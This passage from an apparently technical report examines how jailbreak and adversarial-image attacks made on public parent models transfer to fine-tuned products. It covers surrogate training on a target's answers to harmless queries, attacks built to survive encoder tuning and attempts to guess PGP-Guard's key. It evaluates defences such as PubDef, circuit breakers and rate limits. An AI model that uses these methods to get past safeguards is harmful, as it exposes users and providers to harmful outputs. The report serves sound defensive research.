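Ordinary images kept a good part of their effect when the firm left the encoder unchanged, but lost all of it when the firm fine-tuned the encoder. The smaller model showed the same pattern. From these columns alone, a firm could conclude that fine-tuning the encoder makes its product safe.

The last column shows that this conclusion would be wrong. Wang and colleagues designed their attack to tolerate small changes in the encoder's weights. It succeeded at least 86.5% of the time on every child, and about 96% of the time on children of the smaller model with a tuned encoder. The firm's fine-tuning had defeated one method of making the image, but the child still had the weakness it inherited.

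Fine-tuning the connector barely affected transfer in this study, while training a separate connector was enough to block it in the earlier one. These findings are compatible because the child's connector here started from the parent's finished one and probably stayed close to it, while the earlier models had to learn the link between image and text largely from scratch.

Several features of the test make the new attack look stronger than it might be in practice. The researchers set no limit on how much the image could change, so a person would probably notice something odd about it. They also altered the accompanying text to encourage the kind of reply their scoring counted as a success. The scoring looked for particular words and didn't check whether the reply contained anything harmful.

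On the fully tuned 7-billion-parameter child, the text and the new image together succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the image alone and 1.9% for the text alone. By this measure, an attacker who could submit an image but not control the text would succeed much less often.

A separate test gives better evidence that the image does harm. The researchers gave the same child model 1,225 text openings that tend to lead to offensive continuations, this time without altering the text. An automatic classifier found offensive content in 15.1% of the continuations without an attack and 58.2% of those with the new image. With ordinary attack images, the figure was between 8% and 11%, lower than with no attack.

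The researchers also fine-tuned only the language model on 205,000 general examples, with no focus on safety. The resulting child failed to refuse 45.4% of harmful requests even without an attack, compared with 0.4% for the parent. The chatbots in the text study, by contrast, kept refusing plain requests after fine-tuning, so a firm can't assume its own child will behave like either group.

Adding an ordinary image, perturbed within a budget of 16/255, doubled the share of requests that child model failed to refuse, to 91.0%, though the model gave the exact reply the attacker wanted only 3.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of these jailbreaks came from the general loss of safety, but the doubling suggests that the image also had an effect of its own. A test with random perturbations of similar strength would have shown whether the attack or the distortion caused the increase.

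The new attack transferred poorly to models that weren't built on the parent, including Qwen2.5-VL, the next model in the same family. As with the two sizes of Llama 2, sharing a brand name was little help to the attacker. Tan and colleagues also adapted the attack to text, where it succeeded only 25% of the time on average, slightly more often than the standard method. Its success with images therefore doesn't show that the approach works well against language models.

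### Similarity without a known common parent

Two models may process text in similar ways because they share weights, but separate models can also become alike through training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured how much this similarity helps an attacker. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

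They compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the internal features of 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbour links in two models, their similarity is

$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

If two models agree on 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their two lists together contain 150 different neighbours, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5.

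Like CKA, this measure ignores rotations of a model's internal space, which is acceptable here because the attacker changes only the text.

The researchers then tried 10,329 existing jailbreak prompts on every model and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model. They called the average harmfulness of the ten answers the prompt's *strength*. They counted a prompt as successful on a model if the most harmful of the ten answers scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This criterion fits an attacker who can try the same prompt ten times.

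For each pair of models, the researchers scored how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. None of the highly similar pairs had a low score. Some dissimilar pairs also had high scores, so low similarity doesn't protect a model. The relation between similarity and score was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The score measures how predictable transfer is, so a pair could have a high score even if few prompts worked on the second model.

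The finding about strength affects how to interpret results from the probe that predicts transfer from a parent's hidden states. If prompts that work more reliably on one model are also more likely to work on another, part of the stronger attack's advantage may come from producing prompts that work better on the parent.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could make a surrogate more like the target. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained the surrogate on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. They added examples of the surrogate's own refusals to preserve its safety training. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to sharing about 59 neighbours out of 100 instead of 44.

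Both existing jailbreak prompts and new ones made on the surrogate transferred better after this training in all three pairs. The researchers conclude that greater similarity caused the better transfer, but the training also changed the surrogate's style and behaviour, and the experiment can't fully separate these effects.

The result weakens the protection a firm gets from hiding its parent model, because an attacker who doesn't know the parent can still make a surrogate more like the product. Using as many prompts as the experiments did would mean sending tens of thousands of queries, and the provider could notice that volume. But every query would be harmless, so a filter that looks only for dangerous requests would not block them. The training experiments did not include a surrogate built on the target's own parent, so it is unclear how much of such a surrogate's advantage an attacker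 could gain by training one built on a different parent.

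## Measures that reduce transfer from the parent

A firm that builds on a public parent can change its model so that attacks developed on the parent work less often, or change the surrounding product so that a successful attack does less harm. Either kind of measure can seem more effective than it is if the attacker in the test doesn't know about it. For example, fine-tuning Qwen2-VL's image encoder completely stopped ordinary attack images but did little against an attack designed to tolerate changes in the encoder.

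### Tuning more of the weights

The more a firm's training changes the parent's features, the less an attack on those features should carry over. In the results described earlier, fine-tuning gave one video system some protection, but a stronger attack removed most of it. Tan and colleagues found that full fine-tuning protected chatbots hardly better than adapters did, and that preference training afterwards helped only modestly.

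The main drawback of freezing fewer layers is that it requires more training data. A child with few examples can lose most of its accuracy, as the face recogniser did. An attacker can also respond by tuning several children from the same parent and looking for inputs that fool all of them. A firm should tune as many layers as its data support, and it should measure the protection before relying on it. Merging several children doesn't replace this tuning, because averaging their weights moves them back towards the parent.

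### Adversarial training and robust parents

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by including them in its training. At each step, the developer looks for the change within the perturbation budget that most raises the current model's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input. The aim is to find the weights θ that achieve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

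The search for δ usually takes several PGD steps, and each one needs another pass through the network, which slows training. The loss of ordinary accuracy is often a bigger drawback. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) ran 264 transfer attacks on image classifiers and recorded accuracy under the most successful one. On ImageNet, an undefended network had 80.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. The best adversarially trained network of the same design had 36.2% accuracy under attack, but only 63.0% on clean images.

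A firm that can't afford this training could start from a parent already trained to resist attacks. If the firm freezes the parent, the resistance should carry over, because an attacker who can't move the features far will find it harder to push them across the head's decision boundaries. The earlier comparison of encoders suggests that full fine-tuning may undo this resistance.

### Adversarially trained models as surrogates

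Adversarial training also changes how useful a model is to an attacker. Awad and colleagues trained 36 image architectures this way and obtained a conventionally trained version of each. They developed attacks on eight smaller models, four of each kind, and tried them on 16 larger ones. The table gives the larger models' average accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Conventionally trained victims | Adversarially trained victims |
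|---|---|---|
| Conventionally trained | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks than conventional ones, whether or not the victim was adversarially trained. Adversarial training made the victim less vulnerable to attacks from a conventional surrogate but more vulnerable to attacks from an adversarially trained one. Adversarially trained surrogates also kept their advantage when the surrogate was a convolutional network and the victim a vision transformer, or the reverse.

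Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different models rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture. On a photograph of an ostrich, one adversarially trained network relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while the conventionally trained version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. An attack that disrupts the bird's shape is more likely to affect other models than one that disrupts a texture only one model uses. A few pictures like this illustrate the explanation but are not enough to establish it.

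The researchers trained the victim models to withstand changes of 2/255 but attacked them with changes of 16/255, so the 13.16% figure doesn't show that adversarial training fails against changes of the size it was meant for. One network, DenseNet121, classified 63.5% of clean images correctly after adversarial training, but only 33.3% under a direct PGD attack at 2/255 and 8.1% at 5/255. The victims therefore had little resistance left at 16/255.

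The finding matters most to developers who publish weights. Releasing an adversarially trained model may help those who build on it, but it also gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other people's products. If a firm keeps its weights private, its adversarial training doesn't give outsiders a new surrogate. Awad and colleagues argue that evaluations should measure both how well a model resists attacks and how well attacks made on it transfer to other models. Developers can run the transfer test before release.

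When a firm builds on a public robust encoder, an attacker can use the same encoder as a surrogate that is both matched and robust. This study didn't measure that combination, because every surrogate differed in architecture from every victim. Its result is also in some tension with the ranking of defended classifiers described earlier, which showed no significant link between a surrogate's robustness and transfer.

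### Training against attacks from public models

Sitawarin and colleagues also proposed a defence, PubDef, that trains a classifier on attacks made on public models instead of on the classifier itself. Because those models don't change during training, the developer can make all the attacks in advance:

1. Sort the public models for the task by how their developers trained them. The four groups are ordinary training, adversarial training against changes to each pixel, adversarial training against changes of limited total length, and training to cope with corrupted images.
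2. Choose one model from each group.
3. Use PGD to make altered versions of the training images on each chosen model, and save them.
4. Train the new classifier on clean images and saved attacks together, choosing one source at random at each step.

On ImageNet, the classifier trained with PubDef had 78.6% accuracy on clean images and 63.0% under the most successful of the 264 attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, PubDef reached 96.1% and 88.6%, compared with 85.3% and 68.8% for the best adversarially trained network.

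Training used at most four of the 264 combinations of source model and attack method, yet the classifier resisted most of the others. Accuracy under the worst unseen attack was lower than under the worst seen one by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points on ImageNet. The choice of sources mattered more than their number. Leaving out the corruption-trained source lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points. Training on all 24 public models instead of four raised it by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. Attacks made jointly on four models did slightly less damage than the strongest attack made on a single model.

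PubDef can also be cheaper than adversarial training. If T is the time for one pass of adversarial training over the data, N passes take NT. PubDef takes about 16T to make the attacks and 0.2T for each pass, or

$$16T + 0.2NT.$$

For 50 passes, this is 26T instead of 50T. The two methods' totals are equal at 20 passes, so PubDef's would be higher for a firm that fine-tunes for only two or three passes, unless it reuses the saved attacks for several models.

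The defence protects against only a narrow class of attackers. A white-box PGD attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, so the weights have to stay secret. The researchers also assumed that attackers can't train or fine-tune a model, and they acknowledge that a privately trained surrogate might get past the defence. Someone who already has the victim's parent model can make one fairly easily.

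A firm could adapt the method by using the parent and several children it tunes itself as additional source models. It should include feature-level attacks, because these need no task labels. Sitawarin and colleagues didn't test this version, but their results suggest that it is better to choose sources trained in different ways than to collect many similar siblings. An attacker who knows about the defence would tune a child with the same method and develop attacks against it, so the retest should do the same.

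### Separate copies for separate users

Some attackers buy a sibling model from the target's provider and develop their attacks on it. The provider could try to make each customer's copy different enough that an attack on one fails on another. Rearranging the weights without changing the outputs won't achieve this, because any input that fools one copy will fool them all. Tuning the copies on different data changes their outputs, but Tan and colleagues still found moderate transfer between siblings tuned for different tasks.

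Developers have also trained groups of classifiers to have different weaknesses. Sitawarin and colleagues tested two such methods, DVERGE and TRS, each combined with adversarial training. Under the worst transfer attack on CIFAR-10, DVERGE kept 59.6% accuracy and TRS kept 66.7%, slightly less than the best single adversarially trained network. On the harder CIFAR-100, TRS kept 39.1%, compared with 32.8% for the single network. Both methods combine several models into one classifier, so these results don't measure how well an attack would transfer between copies sold to different customers.

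Switching at random among separate models also has limits. In a small experiment with four public models as sources of attacks, Sitawarin and colleagues trained four classifiers, each to resist attacks from one source. When attacker and defender both chose optimally, random switching among the classifiers was 73.0% accurate under attack. A single classifier trained against all four sources was between 90.4% and 96.3% accurate, depending on which source the attacker used.

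Training a child model's features to differ from its parent's is more promising if the firm has enough data. When Chen and colleagues did this to hide the parent from fingerprinting, the classifiers kept their accuracy and the fingerprint usually failed. Their test doesn't show how much the training would reduce transfer attacks. An attacker could also still train a surrogate on the product's answers.

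### PGP-Guard, a secret change before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues propose a defence called PGP-Guard against their own jailbreak attack. Before fine-tuning, the firm rearranges and rescales the parent's weights without changing its outputs. A secret key determines the arrangement. The firm then fine-tunes this altered parent, while the attacker has only the original.

The defence makes two changes. In each block that processes tokens separately, the firm shuffles the hidden units and reorders the connections on either side to match. In the attention layers, it multiplies some weights by random factors and divides the weights they combine with by the same factors. If Q and K are the matrices of queries and keys, whose products set the attention weights, and A is a diagonal matrix of factors, then

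$$(QA)(KA^{-1})^{\top} = QK^{\top}.$$

Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) designed both changes, in *Disrupting Model Merging*, to stop others from merging a published model into their own. Merging combines weights position by position, so it fails if one model has its units in a different order. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) also describes such defences as disrupting the arithmetic that merging needs. A prompt attack doesn't combine any weights, so success against merging is no reason to expect these changes to work against a prompt attack.

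In reported tests on children of Llama 2 7B, PGP-Guard cut the transfer success rate from 69.6% to 18.2%. The attack works on the parent 87% of the time, so of the prompts that worked on the parent, the share that also worked on a child fell from about 80% to 21%. Across the children of all eight parents, the average success rate fell from 75.9% to 26.1%.

The altered parent and the ordinary one give the same answer to every prompt, so any jailbreak that works on one works on the other. If the defence protects the child, it must do so by changing what happens during fine-tuning.

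#### Why shuffling should have no effect

Let Π be the shuffle, applied to all the weights θ. Since it doesn't change the outputs, L(Πθ) = L(θ), and the gradients are shuffled copies of each other: ∇L(Πθ) = Π∇L(θ). One step of gradient descent from the shuffled parent gives

$$\Pi\theta - \eta\,\Pi\nabla L(\theta) = \Pi\big(\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)\big),$$

where η is the learning rate. The result is a shuffled copy of what the firm would have got without the defence, and the same is true after every later step. The finished child therefore has the same outputs, and the same weaknesses, as an ordinary child.

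*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves this for gradient descent on the same batches of data and argues that it extends to Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also concludes that it holds for Adam, because Adam treats every weight separately. In practice, rounding errors or a different random seed could still make the two children differ slightly, but neither depends on the secret key.

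#### How rescaling could have an effect

Rescaling can change the training path. Suppose the model multiplies together two weights, both equal to 1, and Adam's first step lowers each by 0.01. Their product falls from 1 to 0.9801. If the firm first rescales the weights to 2 and 0.5, their product is still 1, and Adam still lowers each by 0.01. The product then falls to 1.99 × 0.49 = 0.9751, a drop about 25% larger. To match the original path, the larger weight would have to fall by 0.02 and the smaller by 0.005.

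*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) proves that two models with the same outputs but differently scaled weights generally don't stay equivalent when trained with the same AdamW settings. AdamW is a version of Adam that developers often use to train language models. For this pair of weights, rescaling acts like a higher learning rate.

This makes protection possible but doesn't explain why it would be so strong. Tan and colleagues also found that changing the learning rate or the number of training passes had little effect on transfer. The protected children of Llama 2 7B had almost the same loss on ordinary test data as the unprotected ones. An uneven change in the attention layers could affect jailbreaks more than a uniform change in learning rate, but the researchers didn't test shuffling and rescaling separately, so we can't tell which, if either, produced the fall.

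The rescaling itself may also be flawed. Llama models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key. Scaling the two numbers in a pair by different factors would change the attention weights, so both need the same factor. The attention formula in the paper leaves out this rotation. If the code drew every factor independently, the altered parent's outputs would no longer exactly match the original's, and some of the protection could come from that difference. A firm can check by comparing the outputs of the original and altered parents before fine-tuning.

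#### Guessing the key, and other tests the defence needs

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the method but not the key. The attacker applies a random key to the parent, tunes a surrogate from it and uses the surrogate to make attack prompts. The researchers made ten attempts for each of three parents, each taking about 12 GPU hours, and recorded the highest success rate for each fine-tuning task. These maximums averaged 29.9%, compared with a 25.3% success rate for the attack without guessing on protected children of the same three parents.

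The best of ten noisy results will usually beat the average, so the increase doesn't show that a random key helps. With 100 prompts per trial, chance would typically add about six points. The low success rate doesn't show that the key protects the child either. If the shuffle has no effect on training, the attacker doesn't need to guess it. They may not need the exact scaling factors either, since they could tune several children with different factors and look for prompts that work on all of them. The researchers didn't test that attack.

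A firm that wants to use PGP-Guard should first tune five children on the same data in the same order:

| Child | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No change to the parent | How well attacks transfer without the defence |
| No change, different random seed | How much transfer varies by chance |
| Shuffled only | Whether shuffling has no effect, as the mathematics implies |
| Rescaled only | Whether the changed training path reduces transfer |
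| Shuffled and rescaled | Whether the full defence does better than rescaling alone |

If shuffling alone reduces transfer more than a new seed does, the firm should look for an error in the code or the test before trusting the result. It should also attack each child directly. If a protected child is just as vulnerable to direct attack as an unprotected one, the protection has made it less like its parent without making it more robust.

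The reported effects on performance are small. On children of Llama 2 7B, accuracy in school mathematics rose from 28.3% to 29.3% with the defence, while the share of valid code fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming task and from 100% to 96.1% on another. The altered weights have to stay private because an attacker who has them could, as Tan and colleagues accept, closely approximate the key.

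### General jailbreak defences in the same comparison

Tan and colleagues tested six existing defences against the same attack. The averages below cover the children of all eight parents.

| Defence | How it works | Average transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 75.9% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects prompts that a language model finds improbable | 75.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | Shows the model harmful requests and refusals before each prompt | 70.1% |
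| Self-reminder | Adds a system prompt about answering responsibly | 69.6% |
| Safety examples | Adds 1,000 harmful requests with refusals to the tuning data | 64.9% |
| Intent examples | Adds 1,000 examples labelled with the user's intent | 59.7% |
| Circuit breaker | Trains adapters to disrupt the internal features behind harmful answers | 58.6% |
| PGP-Guard | Alters the parent before fine-tuning | 26.1% |

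The perplexity filter had no effect because the attack produces fairly natural text, but the filter may still stop attacks that add strings of odd tokens. Extra instructions in the prompt lowered the attack's success rate by about six points, and extra training lowered it by 11 to 17. The circuit breaker was the most effective of the six measures, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded against it.

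The comparison favours PGP-Guard, because the researchers designed it for this attack. The comparison also doesn't show how well the defences work together. For instance, a firm could train on intent examples and add a circuit breaker, but it can't predict the combined effect by adding the two reductions, because both defences may stop the same prompts.

### Measures around the model

#### Input processing and random noise

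A product can crop, resize, compress or add noise to an image before passing it to the model. This may remove a fragile perturbation, but an attacker can apply similar processing while making the image and keep only changes that survive it. Hu and colleagues' attack on CLIP-based systems included random resizing. The processing can also make the product less accurate, as random cropping did in Chen and colleagues' fingerprinting test.

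Noise works better against query attacks, because random variation in the product's answers makes it harder for the attacker to tell which changes helped. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using the Square attack with a limit of 1,000 queries per image.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the query attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.2% |
| Undefended, with noise | 92.0% | 53.2% |
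| PubDef | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| PubDef, with noise | 92.6% | 75.6% |

The noise lowered clean accuracy by about four points. An attacker could submit each image several times and average the answers, but this needs more queries, which a rate limit can restrict. These gains don't apply to a transfer attack, because the attacker makes the input without using the product's answers. Noise is therefore most useful alongside a defence against transfer, to stop the attacker from switching to queries.

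#### Limiting feedback and monitoring use

The provider can return only the final label instead of confidence scores, limit how many queries each account sends, and look for long runs of similar inputs. These measures take little effort to add and make it harder to fingerprint the product or train a surrogate on its answers. They can't stop an attack that was prepared in advance and arrives as a single input.

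An attacker who has the parent model also gains fairly little from feedback. Against children of Llama 2 7B, blocking all feedback would have lowered the success rate of Tan and colleagues' attack by only about ten points.

Monitoring should therefore also cover what happens after an input arrives. An attack that looked normal on arrival may show up in logs of accepted faces, blocked uploads or an assistant's actions. The firm can also save inputs from known attacks and run them again whenever it updates the model. Withholding the parent's name may delay an attacker, but it doesn't replace these measures once someone identifies the parent.

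#### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

A product can treat the model's answer as one piece of evidence instead of acting on it alone. The office door could require a card as well as a face. An email assistant could draft a reply but need the user's approval to send it, and it shouldn't have access to files the task doesn't require. If a face attack succeeds 40% of the time but only one attacker in 20 can also get a valid card, the chance of entry falls to 2%, provided the two are independent.

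This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker fooled the model, so it also works against direct attacks and ordinary mistakes. It takes the user time, and it fails if people approve every request without reading it. A second AI model gives weaker protection than a card, because an attacker may find an input that fools both models. If a firm adds one, it should choose a model with a different parent and a different kind of training, then test both models on inputs made using both parents together.

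### Choosing measures for a deployment

#### An unchanged open model

The attacker already has the model's weights, so the firm should start by limiting what the model can access and do. It can then add a separate filter that it keeps private, followed by rate limits and monitoring. If the remaining risk is too high, the firm should train the model to resist attacks. Rearranging its weights without further training would not protect it.

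To retest, the team should attack the downloaded weights directly with several methods, then send the resulting inputs through the whole product. The difference between the two success rates shows how much the surrounding measures help against an attacker who doesn't know about them. The team should then repeat the test with an attacker who has a similar filter and knows how the product processes inputs.

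#### A frozen encoder

The first step is again to set limits on wrong answers, because the attacker can reproduce most of the model's computation. If the firm has enough data, the next step is to train the encoder against attacks made on the parent, following the adapted version of PubDef. Training only the head on attacked images can't fully solve the problem, because no head can distinguish two images with the same features.

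A firm without enough data can try a more robust parent and keep it frozen, accepting some loss of accuracy. Input processing is another option if it still works in tests where the attacker knows about it.

The team should begin the retest with feature-level attacks on several layers of the public parent. It should then build a surrogate with the same defence but different data and a different random seed, and attack that. If the firm has switched to a robust parent, the team should use that parent as a surrogate and compare the new product with the old one on clean and attacked inputs.

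#### A fully tuned model

Transfer to fully tuned models varies so much that the firm should measure it before paying for a defence. If attacks still transfer to an image classifier, the firm can add attacks made on the parent and several siblings to its tuning data. For a chatbot, the firm can start with safety or intent examples and a circuit breaker, and restrict the tools the chatbot can use. PGP-Guard is worth trying only if the firm can also run the five-child test.

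The retest can use the same mix of surrogates as the transfer test described earlier, but some siblings should have the same defence as the product, because a serious attacker may copy that defence. For a chatbot, the team should also send the harmful requests with no attack added, to check that the new training hasn't weakened its refusals.

After each round of training, the team should rerun the saved attacks and also make new ones. The saved attacks show whether an old weakness has returned, but a model can learn to resist those inputs and still fail on new ones made by the same method.
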